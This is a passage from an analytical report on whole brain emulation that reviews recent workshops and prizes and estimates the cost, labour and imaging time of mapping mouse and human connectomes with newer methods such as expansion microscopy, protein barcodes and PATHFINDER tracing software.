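Foresight held another neurotechnology workshop in San Francisco in 2025. Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology Workshop* (2025) describes the participants as a "tightly curated set" of 60. More established figures in neuroscience attended than before, including Ed Boyden, a co-inventor of expansion microscopy, Surya Ganguli of Stanford, and Viren Jain of Google. The programme included talks called "When and How can we Simulate the Brain?" and "Connectomics: What's Possible in 5 Years?" (Foresight Institute, 2025).

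The discussions were held under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids participants to reveal who said what. Foresight released recordings of several talks but doesn't seem to have published any cost and time estimates since its 2024 figures. It also appears to have no emulation workshop planned for 2026. In October 2026, the only upcoming workshop on its *Neurotechnology* page was about AI for science.

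The Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit devoted to whole brain emulation, held its own workshop in February 2025 on how to turn brain data into working models and how to tell whether those models are right. According to the foundation's *Carboncopies Connect* (2025), the neuroscientist Konrad Kording argued there that inferring function from data is fundamentally hard, especially at scale, and may require measurements of molecules. His argument matters for the Berkeley estimate because Rao lists a "Kording approach" among the options for that step.

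Carboncopies has responded with the Brain Emulation Challenge. Its staff generate synthetic brains whose wiring and rules they know completely, and other researchers try to reconstruct them from simulated scans and recordings. Staff can then check the reconstructions against the full answer, which nobody has for a real brain. The foundation claims in a newsletter that the question is no longer whether emulation is becoming feasible but how quickly researchers can find methods that work. That seems premature, because there is still no validated working model of any brain, even one with a few hundred neurons, as the foundation concedes in the same newsletter.

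Carboncopies and the Brain Preservation Foundation also offer $100,000 to the first researchers to decode a non-trivial memory from a static map of synapses. Carboncopies hopes that someone will do so "within the next few years". Success would be direct evidence that a scan can capture what a personal emulation needs. At an event in November 2025, the panel was still discussing what should count as non-trivial. The two foundations have since begun to draft example studies to make the target clearer.

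### The delayed roadmap and the mouse prize

The 2023 participants broadly agreed that the 2008 roadmap needed an update, and they outlined the new version's chapters and audience. Foresight Institute planned to publish this "roadmap 2.0" at the 2024 workshop, but it wasn't ready by then. In Berkeley, a group of six, including Sandberg, Rao and Randal Koene of Carboncopies, estimated that it needed a few more months and put two people in charge to make sure it was finished. The group planned chapters on criteria for success, validation, the main approaches and their timelines.

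No version 2.0 seems to have appeared. In December 2025, the Carboncopies Foundation wrote that it "continuously" updates the roadmap, and State of Brain Emulation Report's *Resources* (2025) lists the 2008 document without a successor. In practice, the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, which Freeman and Schons began in November 2024, now does much of what version 2.0 was meant to do. Sandberg called it the most useful quantitative update to the roadmap he had seen. The roadmap group was small and probably had little funding, so its delay is weak evidence about laboratory schedules, but it shows that the participants could misjudge even a short project.

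The mouse prize got somewhat further. Its forerunner was a 2023 working group's plan to "upload" a mouse for about $10 million by recording its whole life on video and audio. The group would train a neural network on the recordings, scan the mouse's brain, and compare the model with the animal on new tasks. In 2024 Foresight announced a $1 million prize for an activity-trained mouse emulation, alongside a proposed $20 million programme of grants and a grand prize for emulation.

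The mouse prize did open, and it had three stages. For the first, Foresight Institute asked for proposals to collect data on mice behaving in varied, natural ways in a particular environment, with neural recordings that might improve predictions of what the animal does next. The later stages are for models, which the organisers would evaluate on such data. Foresight still said that it administered the prize in its listing for the 2025 workshop, *Foresight’s 2025 Neuro BCI, WBE, & AGI Workshop* (2025). By October 2026, its neurotechnology page no longer mentioned the prize, and there is no sign that anyone has won.

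The prize is worth a twentieth of what the Berkeley participants thought a mouse emulation trained on brain activity would cost, so entrants would need most of their money from elsewhere. The first-stage data is meant mainly for predicting a mouse's next behaviour. Unless the later stages add a test of internal activity, a model could win by predicting behaviour well even if it worked quite differently from a mouse's brain.

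## How new imaging and automated tracing lowered the mouse estimate

The Berkeley participants estimated that a mouse connectome would cost $30–400 million only because they expected software to do nearly all the proofreading. Schons expected something similar in his 2026 essay, writing that recent breakthroughs could make it possible to map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. The three breakthroughs he names are expansion microscopy good enough to trace wiring, protein barcodes from E11 Bio, and PATHFINDER, a neuron-tracing program from Google Research. All three work on real mouse tissue, but so far only in volumes that are tiny compared with a whole brain.

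### What one cubic millimetre took

The MICrONS block of mouse visual cortex shows how much labour mapping took before these methods. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) gives its size as 1.3 × 0.87 × 0.82 mm, or 0.93 mm³, which is about 1/485 of a 450 mm³ mouse brain. The team first recorded some 76,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, which makes this an aligned dataset. They then spent twelve days cutting the block into sections, with people working in shifts around the clock so that someone could stop the machine before it ruined several sections in a row.

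Five automated electron microscopes took about six months to image the sections and produced 2 petabytes of data. At that pace, twenty microscopes would take about 60 years to image a whole mouse brain. Wellcome's estimate of five years was therefore already based on microscopes about twelve times faster, roughly the speed of the 91-beam instruments.

Software detected 524 million synapses in the images. In small samples that people had marked by hand, 96% of its detections were real and it found 89% of the synapses. It also traced dendrites (the branches on which a neuron receives its input) so accurately that 99% of the incoming synapses it assigned to a neuron belonged to that neuron.

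Axons were much harder. By September 2024, proofreaders had corrected the axons of 1,433 of the 84,035 neurons that the software had separated, or 1.7%, and had followed some further than others. Bae and colleagues report that an axon takes 100 to 1,000 edits and that a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 axon-extending edits a week. One axon therefore takes from a day to two and a half weeks, which supports the 40 hours that Zanichelli and colleagues give for a difficult cortical neuron.

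By then the dataset contained just over a million edits, about 164,000 of them made by software. If the human edits each took as long as extending an axon, people had spent 30 to 45 person-years on them, about as much as on the entire fly brain. That labour would cost under $1 million at $10 an hour or $3–4.5 million at $50 an hour, and it corrected the axons of only about one neuron in sixty.

### Tracing neurons with a light microscope

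Expansion microscopy has existed since 2015, but until recently nobody could use it to trace every neuron in a piece of tissue. In *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* (2025), Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues showed that this was possible with a method they call LICONN. Most of the team work at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria or Google Research.

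1. Technicians fill the mouse's blood vessels with a fixative that contains acrylamide, an ingredient of the gel. This lets the brain's proteins bond to the gel later.
2. They slice the brain, form a gel inside each slice and let it swell about fourfold. At this point they can add antibodies that mark particular proteins.
3. A second gel, which does not swell, holds the tissue open while a third forms and expands it further, to about 16 times its original length in each direction.
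4. They stain all the protein in the tissue and image it on a spinning-disk confocal microscope, a standard laboratory instrument that scans about 300 points at once.

The microscope resolves details about 280 nm wide and 730 nm deep. In tissue that has swollen 16-fold, those sizes correspond to about 20 nm and 50 nm in the original brain, which is just fine enough to resolve the thinnest axons.

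Tavakoli and colleagues imaged 0.95 million cubic microns of mouse cortex, about a thousandth of the MICrONS block, in 6.5 hours. At that speed, one microscope would need about 350 years to image a 450 mm³ brain. Finishing in five years would take 70 microscopes running continuously.

Other light microscopes are much faster. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* describes an experiment by Wang and colleagues with a light-sheet microscope, which illuminates a thin plane of tissue at a time. They swelled a mouse olfactory bulb twofold, to about 260 mm³, and imaged it in ten days. That is roughly 700 million voxels per second, about 40 times LICONN's rate. But the images were too coarse to reconstruct some dendrites and synapses.

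*Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* assumes that 4.5-fold expansion would fix this by shrinking the voxels to about 12 × 12 × 30 nm. This is doubtful, since smaller voxels do not sharpen a blurred image. A light microscope resolves 200–300 nm at best, so after 4.5-fold expansion anything finer than about 45–65 nm stays blurred, and the thinnest axons are about 50 nm across. LICONN's 16-fold expansion is safer. At LICONN's voxel size and Wang and colleagues' imaging speed, one light-sheet microscope would need about eight years to image a mouse brain. Two would need a little over four, so imaging time would not rule out a five-year map if that speed holds in more strongly expanded tissue.

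The evidence on accuracy comes from very small samples. In one test, two people traced 37 stretches of axon, totalling 0.88 mm, without seeing the fluorescent label that showed each axon's true course. They took a wrong path once, which is a rate of 1.1 errors per millimetre. Because this rate rests on a single error, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 6 per millimetre.

The team tested automated tracing on 83,825 cubic microns of the hippocampus, less than a ten-thousandth of a cubic millimetre. They used flood-filling networks, Google's established segmentation software, which starts at a point inside a neuron and fills outwards until it reaches the edge. They then compared the result with 99 pieces of axon and dendrite traced by hand.

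| Stage | Share of the hand-traced paths reproduced correctly | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| First segmentation | 80.1% | 413 splits, no merges |
| After software joined fragments | 92.8% | 31 splits |
| After manual proofreading | 95.6% | one merge; no splits in axons or dendrite trunks |

Most of the remaining error came from dendritic spines, the small bumps on dendrites where most excitatory synapses sit. Tavakoli and colleagues consider the accuracy of automated tracing in their light-microscope images comparable to the best results from electron microscopy. But the hand-traced axons in this test totalled only 1.8 mm, so even finding no axon splits would not rule out a true rate of more than one per millimetre. The average piece of axon in the volume was 19 microns long, while the longest excitatory axon that proofreaders followed in MICrONS was 18.9 mm, about a thousand times longer.

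LICONN may eventually matter more for emulation than for the cost of a map, because inferring function from structure will probably require a lot of the molecular detail it provides. Using antibodies against two proteins, the team could directly distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses, and found that about 90% of the inputs to a sample of cortical dendrites were excitatory.

### Giving each neuron a protein barcode

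Even in a sharp image, software has to distinguish thousands of similar grey fibres running side by side. E11 Bio's method, PRISM, makes neurons easier to tell apart. Researchers inject viruses that carry genes for small protein tags. Each neuron receives a random combination of these genes and makes the corresponding proteins, which spread to the ends of its branches. The researchers then expand the tissue and image it repeatedly, staining for a few tags each time. If two fragments carry the same combination of tags, they probably belong to the same neuron.

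Earlier methods gave neurons different colours but produced only a few hundred distinguishable hues (E11 Bio, 2025). *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context*, a preprint by E11 Bio and its collaborators, reports a more than 750-fold increase in label diversity. Payne describes a demonstration with 18 tags, each present or absent, which allows 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations.

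That is still far too few to identify every neuron in a mouse. With 70 million neurons and 262,144 equally common barcodes, each barcode would belong to about 270 neurons. For 99% of neurons to have a unique barcode, the method would need about 33 tags, even if every tag appeared in half the neurons and was always read correctly. In reality, some combinations will be much more common than others. And if the microscope misread each tag 1% of the time, about one in six readings of an 18-tag barcode would contain a mistake.

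For most proofreading, though, a barcode does not have to be unique. When an axon seems to stop, the software only chooses among the fragments near the break, and 262,144 combinations are enough to distinguish a few dozen candidates. Barcodes can also help where a section is missing or the signal fades, since the software can compare the fragments on either side of the gap. Software that works from shape alone has to guess across such gaps, so the ability to match fragments across them may be PRISM's biggest advantage.

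E11 Bio's public dataset, *E11bio PRISM*, contains neurons from one small part of the mouse brain, the CA3 region of the hippocampus. To label a whole brain, viruses would have to reach nearly all of its neurons and deliver enough tags to each. Any neuron they missed would need ordinary proofreading. Payne says that E11 Bio's tracing models perform significantly better with barcodes than on greyscale images, but that much work remains before proofreading stops being the bottleneck.

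Barcodes also add a lot of data. At LICONN's voxel size, one image of a whole mouse brain would take up about 185 petabytes. Eighteen barcode images at the same resolution would bring the total to about 3.5 exabytes, several times what Wellcome expected from electron microscopes. E11 Bio could reduce the total by imaging the barcodes at a lower resolution than the cell outlines.

### PATHFINDER and the 84-fold saving

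Google's PATHFINDER, released in May 2025, needs no special labels. In *Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER*, Januszewski, Templier and colleagues describe a program that traces fragments of neurons and then looks for possible ways to join them. A neural network scores how plausible each joined shape is as part of a neuron. Schons says the network learned from thousands of reconstructions verified by people and uses features such as branching, curvature and proportions. If a thin axon passes so close to another cell's dendrite that the boundary between them disappears in one image, a program that examines only the point of contact might merge the two. PATHFINDER should reject the merge because the combined shape would look nothing like a normal neuron.

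Januszewski and colleagues tested the program on all the axons in one volume of mouse cortex, which they had imaged with a multi-beam electron microscope. It made about a tenth as many errors as the previous best method. They calculate that proofreaders could work up to 84 times faster than was assumed in earlier estimates for a whole mouse brain.

Schons rounds this to 80-fold and writes that PATHFINDER "can proofread about 67,200 cubic microns of brain tissue per hour". That is almost certainly how much tissue a person can proofread in an hour with PATHFINDER's help, not the speed of the machine alone. The number equals 84 times 800. At 800 cubic microns an hour, proofreading a 450 mm³ brain would take 560 million hours, or about 280,000 person-years, close to the 300,000 at the low end of Mineault and colleagues' range. At 67,200, it would take 6.7 million hours, or about 3,350 person-years.

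A later Google calculation gives nearly the same answer. Januszewski and Rieger (2026), in *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, describe MoGen, a model that generates artificial neuron shapes. Using these shapes for 10% of PATHFINDER's training data reduced its errors by 4.4%, which they say would save 157 person-years of proofreading on a mouse brain. If labour falls in proportion to errors, the developers' figures imply that proofreading the whole brain would take about 3,570 person-years before that saving. Proofreading 480 mm³ at 67,200 cubic microns an hour gives the same total.

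The 84-fold saving also depends on the baseline. Measured against the 100,000 person-years in Wellcome's own summary, it shrinks to about 28-fold. If labour is proportional to errors, cutting errors to a tenth should reduce the work only about tenfold. The remaining factor of eight in the 84-fold saving presumably comes from better images, earlier software improvements, or old estimates that were too high. PATHFINDER therefore shouldn't be credited with the whole reduction, though none of this makes the estimate of 3,570 person-years wrong.

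The MICrONS figures suggest that the estimate is optimistic. It allows 6.7 million hours for about 28 million neurons outside the cerebellum, or about 14 minutes per neuron. The MICrONS proofreaders could make two to four edits in that time. The axons they proofread needed 100 to 1,000 edits each, so even a tenfold reduction in errors would leave 10 to 100. Two differences could explain the gap. Newer methods may avoid the folds and other defects in the MICrONS images, and a person can accept or reject a proposed join much faster than they can search for the next piece of an axon. The estimate still needs to be tested by timing people as they proofread complete neurons.

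### Adding up to $100 million

Dividing Wellcome's $7–21 billion for proofreading by 80 gives about $90–260 million. The low end is the better guide, because the $21 billion figure was most likely based on a million person-years of work, while the 84-fold saving is measured from about 300,000. With PATHFINDER, proofreading a brain of 450–500 mm³ would still take 6.7–7.4 million hours, which would cost $67–89 million at $10–12 an hour, or about $170–185 million at $25 an hour. Proofreading alone could therefore use up the whole $100 million.

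For the other stages, Payne expects light-sheet microscopy of expanded tissue to match electron microscopy at a tenth of the cost. He also expects more efficient software to make segmentation 10 to 100 times cheaper. The table applies those expectations to Wellcome's figures, with PATHFINDER's proofreading hours priced at $10–12 each.

| Stage | Wellcome's estimate, as Schons and Payne report it | With the newer methods |
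|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million | $20–30 million |
| Alignment and segmentation | $800 million | $8–80 million |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | $67–89 million |
| Total | $8–22 billion | $95–200 million |

A total of $100 million is possible, but it requires the lowest cost at nearly every stage, and the table leaves out storage, sample preparation, failed attempts and the development of the methods. The total also combines savings from different kinds of image. Januszewski and colleagues tested PATHFINDER on electron-microscope images, while Payne's cheap imaging depends on expanded tissue. PATHFINDER may well work on images of expanded tissue too, since Google's older segmentation software worked on LICONN images and Michał Januszewski helped to develop both methods. If it does not, a project could use PATHFINDER with electron microscopes, but imaging, segmentation and proofreading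 would then cost about $1.1 billion, plus storage. Barcodes might instead remove most of the proofreading, and the total could then fall below the table's range.

Later in the same essay, Schons expects a first mouse connectome to cost "in the low hundreds of millions" and further ones tens of millions, assuming that software has basically automated proofreading by then. He attributes the difference to up-front costs, especially microscopes. The $100 million in his opening is at the bottom of his range for a first map, and he does not reconcile the two figures.

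*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a short summary of the project's findings, lists a first mouse connectome among projects costing about $100 million or more, and imaging and reconstructing 10 mm³ of mouse brain among those costing about $10 million or more. Scaling the $10 million figure up by volume gives $450 million for a whole brain. These figures are only orders of magnitude, and a large project should have lower unit costs, but they also fit an estimate of a few hundred million dollars better than one of $100 million.

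The 100-fold reduction that Payne forecasts would cut Wellcome's total to $80–220 million. This is not independent support for Schons's estimate, because Schons consulted Payne for the essay and relies on E11 Bio's method as one of his three breakthroughs. A first map for $100–400 million seems a fair reading of the evidence if the new methods work at full scale. Even $400 million would be at most a twentieth of the 2023 estimate.

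The five-year schedule depends less on money. It would end in 2031 if counted from the publication of Schons's essay, two years before BRAIN CONNECTS expects to have its infrastructure ready. Proofreading would take 3,350–3,700 person-years, or about 700 people working for all five years. It would take nearly 1,200 people if they could start only after the first two years of imaging. A well-funded project could hire that many, but the schedule leaves almost no time to develop the method first, and nobody has yet applied it to even 1% of a mouse brain.

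Under Payne's plan, the imaged volume would grow tenfold every year for five years, a 100,000-fold increase. To end with a whole mouse brain, E11 Bio would have to start from about 0.0045 mm³ and reach about half a cubic millimetre by the end of 2026. It would image most of the tissue in the last year, going from 45 mm³ to 450 mm³, which would leave little time to correct mistakes.

### Long axons and whole brains

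The developers of PATHFINDER are more cautious than the essay that cites it. In April 2026, Januszewski and Rieger wrote that reconstructing whole mammalian brains "remains far out of reach". They list a complete mouse brain among upcoming projects but say it will need more innovations like MoGen. The mouse project they describe as recently launched covers only a small section of the brain. Google Research's *a connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* adds that even a fly brain still takes years of human effort to verify and annotate. The team's next goal is to map entire fish brains.

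One reason for caution is that errors accumulate along an axon. If they occur at random at a rate of r per millimetre, the chance of tracing an axon of length L without error is e^(−rL). A 90% chance of tracing the 18.9 mm axon in MICrONS perfectly requires no more than about one error per 180 mm. A rate of one error per millimetre would look excellent in a test on 19-micron fragments, but would leave practically no chance of tracing the whole axon correctly. Many axons in a complete brain will be longer than this one.

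The type of error also matters, because a split loses part of one neuron, while an undetected merge gives each of two neurons the other's connections and can spread if the software attaches more pieces to the combined object. Before correction, the MICrONS segmentation contained 7,050 merged objects, which together combined 17,753 neurons. Google's approach addresses merges directly, since merged objects usually have odd shapes, and most of MoGen's improvement came from fewer merges. Barcodes should help with merges that can't be recognized by shape, such as when two similar axons are swapped where they touch.

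A useful map does not have to be perfect. *Autoproof* (2025) calls guaranteeing the correctness of an entire segmentation "intractable" at current data sizes and accuracy. Projects instead set a target for completeness, such as the share of synapses assigned to well-reconstructed neurons. A lower target saves much labour, because most of the effort goes into thin branches that each have few synapses. The $100 million estimate has no such target, so it is hard to say how complete a map would have to be to meet it. A map for studying typical wiring could leave out many small branches, but a personal emulation might depend on the synapses they carry.

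Automated proofreading is also getting more training data. Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026), in *ConnectomeBench2*, still call proofreading the rate-limiting step, but they have released more than 716,000 expert decisions from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly maps for training software. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (2026) uses some of the mouse and fly decisions to compare general AI models that take images and text with specialist networks. In these tests, a model judges a small piece of tissue (2.5 microns across for the mouse) from either a place an expert edited or a matched control. The tests are useful, but a program working on a whole brain must also find the errors among billions of correct places, where even a low rate of false alarms would create a lot of extra work.

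Handling a whole brain is the least tested part of the plan. Expanded 16-fold in each direction, a mouse brain would become about 1.8 litres of soft gel. The LICONN volume was 22 microns thick, and a cube of tissue as large as a mouse brain would yield about 350 slabs of that thickness. Software would have to follow every axon from slab to slab, and a tear or an uneven stain would affect thousands of neurons. Thicker slabs would mean fewer joins, but antibodies would take longer to soak through them in each of PRISM's several rounds of staining.

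Electron microscopy has a similar difficulty. At 40 nm per section, the same cube would need about 190,000 sections, each with about sixty times the area of a MICrONS section. The MICrONS team had to trim the block again and change the knife partway through, which left two separately processed volumes. They had proofread little of the smaller one when they published.

The developers have answers to some of these problems. Wang and colleagues avoided slicing by using a gel that dissolves under ultraviolet light. They imaged the top layer of the olfactory bulb, dissolved it, and then imaged the layer below. Developers could also use barcodes to reconnect axons across a damaged join. Payne acknowledges that "optical and sample engineering challenges" remain, and says the field still needs better microscopes and faster data processing, among other things. A 10 mm³ reconstruction would test most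 of this at about a fortieth of the final scale. It would contain many long axons and joins between slabs, and the hours people spent on it would show whether 3,570 person-years is a realistic figure for the whole brain.

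## What mapping a human brain would take

A complete map of a mouse brain would cover about 450 times as much tissue as the largest pieces of mammalian brain mapped so far, and a human map would cover more than a million times as much. The best guide to the work involved is a sample of human cortex that Scientific American's *A Cubic Millimeter of a Human Brain Has Been Mapped* puts at about one-millionth of a brain. Researchers at Harvard and Google took almost a decade to map it, according to ScienceAlert's *Amazingly detailed images reveal a single cubic millimeter of human brain*.

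In *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues describe a 1.05 mm³ slab that spans all the layers of the cortex but is only 0.17 mm thick. They cut it into 5,019 sections and imaged them with a 61-beam electron microscope, producing 1.4 petabytes of data. The slab contains about 16,000 neurons, twice as many glia, and about 150 million synapses.

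The map is still far from finished. In manual checks, the software had missed 11% of excitatory synapses and 35% of inhibitory ones, so a model built directly from its output would have too little inhibition. The segmentation also needed an average of 761 corrections per neuron, 257 for merge errors (fragments wrongly joined) and 504 for split errors (fragments wrongly left separate), not counting errors on dendritic spines. A second version, which joined fragments more readily, needed only 638 corrections per neuron, but 400 of them were for merge errors. The team chose the first version as the starting point for proofreading.

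These averages come from 104 neurons, fewer than 1% of those in the sample. Google's *A Browsable Petascale Reconstruction of the Human Cortex* (2021) listed 104 proofread cells three years before the full paper came out. Shapson-Coe and colleagues say no single laboratory could proofread the whole sample by hand, and they have put it online so that anyone can apply to help.

### Scaling up one cubic millimetre

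At the same resolution, images of a whole human brain of 1.2 million mm³ would take up 1.6 million petabytes. At Payne's price for storing a mouse brain in the cloud, more than $1 billion for about 500 petabytes, keeping the raw images would cost more than $3 trillion, which is more than any project could afford. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a program that compresses electron-microscope images up to 128-fold without making the neurons harder to reconstruct. That would reduce the images to about 12,500 petabytes and the cost to about $25 billion, but the project would have to delete the originals as it went along.

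The labour is harder to extrapolate because it isn't clear how long one human neuron takes to proofread. Zanichelli and colleagues report more than 3.5 hours per neuron for this sample. Making 761 corrections in 3.5 hours would require one every 17 seconds. The proofreaders of the MICrONS mouse block made 10 to 15 axon edits an hour, and at that pace a neuron in the human sample would take 50 to 75 hours. Many of the corrections were probably much quicker than following an axon, but 3.5 hours looks like a minimum.

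Proofreading a whole human brain would be unaffordable even at the minimum of 3.5 hours per neuron. Its 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, or 150 million person-years. This overstates the work in one respect, since most human neurons are small cells packed into the cerebellum. At the density of the cortex sample, a whole brain would have only about 19 billion neurons, which would still take 33 million person-years to proofread. These neurons would also be harder to finish than those in the sample, because the sample is a slab only 0.17 mm thick and most of the axons run out of it.

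Google's newer tracing software, PATHFINDER, would greatly reduce this. If one person can proofread 67,200 cubic microns an hour with its help, as Google's mouse figures imply, a human brain would take about 18 billion hours, or 9 million person-years. At $10–12 an hour, that would cost $180–215 billion. A large science project could proofread a mouse brain with the same software, but proofreading a human brain would cost more than most estimates for the entire map. Those estimates therefore depend on software that needs almost no human help.

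Longer axons also require more accurate tracing. An axon that crosses from one side of the human brain to the other can be around 100 mm long. To have a 90% chance of tracing it without a mistake, software could make only about one error per 950 mm. That is about a fifth of the error rate that would give the same chance for the longest excitatory axon traced in MICrONS.

### Microscope-years

Imaging methods can be compared by how many years a single microscope would need to image a whole human brain. At 10 nm resolution, the image would contain 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels. An electron microscope that records 200 million voxels per second, the top of the range in Zanichelli and colleagues, would cover 6.3 mm³ a year and need about 190,000 years for the whole brain.

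In a test of expansion microscopy, Tavakoli and colleagues imaged 0.00095 mm³ of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope running without a break could image about 1.3 mm³ a year. A human brain would take it about 940,000 years, several times longer than the fastest electron microscopes would take.

That microscope recorded 17 million voxels per second. A light-sheet system called ExA-SPIM records 946 million, or 56 times as many, which would reduce the 940,000 microscope-years to about 17,000.

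| Method | Tissue per microscope per year | Microscope-years for a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy, 200 million voxels per second | 6.3 mm³ | 190,000 |
| Electron microscopy, 100 million voxels per second | 3.2 mm³ | 380,000 |
| Electron microscopy, scaled from a mouse projection | 1.8–2.3 mm³ | 530,000–670,000 |
| Expansion microscopy, as tested | 1.3 mm³ | 940,000 |
| Expansion microscopy at ExA-SPIM's speed | 71 mm³ | 17,000 |

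The third row uses another figure from Zanichelli and colleagues, who project that imaging a mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 electron microscopes. At that pace, each would record only about 60 million voxels per second, well below the effective rate of 100–200 million they give elsewhere. They base the projection on a real project with two microscopes, so it may include delays that the general rate leaves out. The 190,000 figure is therefore the optimistic end of the range for electron microscopy.

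The last row depends on a microscope that doesn't exist yet. In tissue expanded fourfold, ExA-SPIM resolves details that were originally about 250 × 250 × 750 nm, so its optics resolve about 1 × 1 × 3 microns. With 16-fold expansion, the same optics would resolve roughly 60 × 60 × 190 nm in the original brain, which is too coarse for software to trace the thinnest axons reliably. Matching Tavakoli and colleagues' resolution with these optics would require the tissue to swell 50- to 60-fold.

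Better lenses would help, and the ExA-SPIM team is developing one that should resolve 50–150 nm sideways at 3- to 12-fold expansion. Zanichelli and colleagues consider this potentially close to what dense tracing requires. Researchers have also expanded fly tissue more than 40-fold. But the estimate of 17,000 microscope-years depends on a sharper system recording as many voxels per second as the present one, which nobody has shown.

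If ExA-SPIM microscopes could map a human brain, finishing in five years would take 3,400 of them. At $175,000–250,000 each, the microscopes alone would cost $600–850 million. Electron microscopes would cost far more. Even at the fastest rate, a five-year scan would take 38,000 instruments at about $4 million each, or about $150 billion, plus roughly the same again for maintenance.

The voxel size and whether proteins are mapped could both change all these figures by a large factor. The coarsest voxels that still allow tracing are roughly 20 nm, and a brain contains one-eighth as many of them as 10 nm voxels. Using 20 nm voxels would cut the 190,000 microscope-years to about 24,000. An emulation may also require data on which proteins sit at each synapse, and technicians can see only a few proteins at a time. Five rounds of staining and imaging would raise the 17,000 microscope-years to about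 85,000.

The tissue would also have to be handled on an industrial scale. A human brain expanded 16-fold in each direction would fill almost 5,000 litres, compared with about 1.8 litres for a mouse brain. If technicians cut the brain into one-millimetre cubes before expanding it, they would have to process about 660 cubes a day for five years, and software would have to follow axons across more than three million cut faces.

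### X-ray imaging of expanded tissue

Logan Collins's proposal would avoid most of the cutting by using X-rays, which pass through much thicker tissue than electrons do. Technicians would swell the brain in a gel and then image it at a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces extremely bright X-ray beams. The microscope would record images from many angles, and a computer would reconstruct the interior, as in a hospital CT scan. Because swelling enlarges the synapses, the microscope could detect them at a coarser, faster setting. Collins proposes that a single dedicated beamline, one experimental station at a synchrotron, could image a human brain in about a year.

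Researchers have demonstrated parts of this separately. Zanichelli and colleagues describe three main results:

- In 2020 one group imaged 0.06 mm³ of tissue at a resolution finer than 100 nm.
- In 2023 another group reached a resolution finer than 40 nm and could see individual synapses, but had to keep the sample extremely cold and embed it in a special resin that withstands radiation.
- In 2024 a third group imaged a whole mouse brain, but only finely enough to see cells.

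Expanding the tissue fivefold in each dimension would improve the resolution from the first experiment's 100 nm to 20 nm, which is enough to trace neurons, but it would also swell a human brain to 150 litres of gel. To finish in a year, the beamline would have to image 4.8 mm³ of gel every second, about 80 times the volume imaged in the 2020 experiment. With voxels 20 nm wide in the original tissue, it would record nearly 5 trillion voxels per second, about 24,000 times as many as the fastest electron microscope in the table.

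The estimate of one year is best read as a design goal. Nobody seems to have published a map made by tracing neurons through X-ray images of expanded tissue, at any speed. A soft gel may also tolerate radiation much less well than the resin used in 2023, and Zanichelli and colleagues say that the method that resolved synapses is still too slow for whole brains. None of this proves Collins wrong, and synchrotron beams are bright enough that large gains are plausible.

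### From a mouse budget to a human one

Schons estimates that the first map of a human brain would cost about $100 billion and each later one tens of billions. He multiplies his estimates for a mouse brain by 1,000 and doesn't assume a particular microscope.

The multiplier of 1,000 is close to the ratio of human to mouse neuron counts, but many of the costs grow with brain volume, which is about 2,700 times larger in a human than in a mouse. If a first mouse map costs $100–400 million, as the evidence on the newer methods suggests, scaling by volume gives $270 billion to $1.1 trillion. Schons also rounds down. He expects a first mouse map to cost in the "low hundreds of millions", and 1,000 times that is a few hundred billion dollars.

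In his favour, part of the first mouse budget would pay for developing the methods, which a human project would not have to repeat 2,700 times. Scaling the price of a later mouse map may be fairer. At $30 million per mouse, a human map would cost $80 billion, so $100 billion is a defensible estimate if the methods are mature and proofreading is nearly free.

The lower price for later human maps is less convincing because it assumes that later projects can reuse the first project's microscopes. That works for mice, because a modest set of microscopes could image one mouse brain in a few years and then be used for the next. A human scan would keep thousands of microscopes running for years, and many would be worn out by the end.

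The table compares the cost per cubic millimetre used in several estimates. The totals in the first three rows are that cost scaled up to a human brain.

| Basis | Cost per mm³ | Whole human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Wellcome's 2023 mouse estimate ($8–22 billion) | $18–49 million | $21–59 trillion |
| Harvard-led project on the mouse hippocampus ($33 million for 10 mm³) | $3.3 million | $4 trillion |
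| Mouse map with newer methods ($100–400 million) | $220,000–890,000 | $270 billion–1.1 trillion |
| Schons's human estimate | $83,000 | $100 billion |
| Berkeley workshop, 2024 | $1,700–3,300 | $2–4 billion |

The totals differ by a factor of more than 5,000, mostly because of proofreading. Wellcome assumes that people do nearly all the proofreading with 2023 methods, while Schons assumes that they do almost none. The workshop's figure is possible only if proofreading is nearly free and imaging is very cheap, and it also has to cover the cost of turning the map into a running emulation.

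Schons's essay has a similar problem. He estimates that the first human emulation would cost tens of billions of dollars, which is less than his estimate for a first human brain map. He says the emulation could easily cost ten times as much. He also expects the first emulations to combine data from many people, so they might not need a complete map of any one brain, but he doesn't offer this as the explanation.

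One of the three advances behind his mouse estimate, E11 Bio's barcodes, may not work for humans, because the barcodes depend on viruses that infect living neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that, in about 0.01 mm³ of mouse hippocampus, the barcodes made automated tracing eight times more accurate than single-colour labelling did. To use them on a human brain, doctors would have to infect nearly all of a living person's neurons. Unless researchers find a way to label dead tissue, a human map will have to rely on software that traces neurons by shape.

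### Preserving and comparing human brains

All these estimates assume a well-preserved brain. The Harvard and Google sample was in excellent condition because it went from the patient into fixative very quickly. Shapson-Coe and colleagues found it as well preserved as tissue from laboratory animals, whose blood vessels researchers flush with fixative, and they conclude that putting fresh human tissue straight into fixative preserves it well.

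This is encouraging for small samples, but fixative takes far longer to soak into a whole brain, and the middle would decay before it arrived. A whole-brain project would have to pump fixative through the blood vessels very soon after death. According to the paper, tissue fixed after a short delay can still be good enough to identify synapses, although it sometimes contains damaged structures that don't appear in fresh samples. Software trained on undamaged samples would probably make more mistakes on this tissue.

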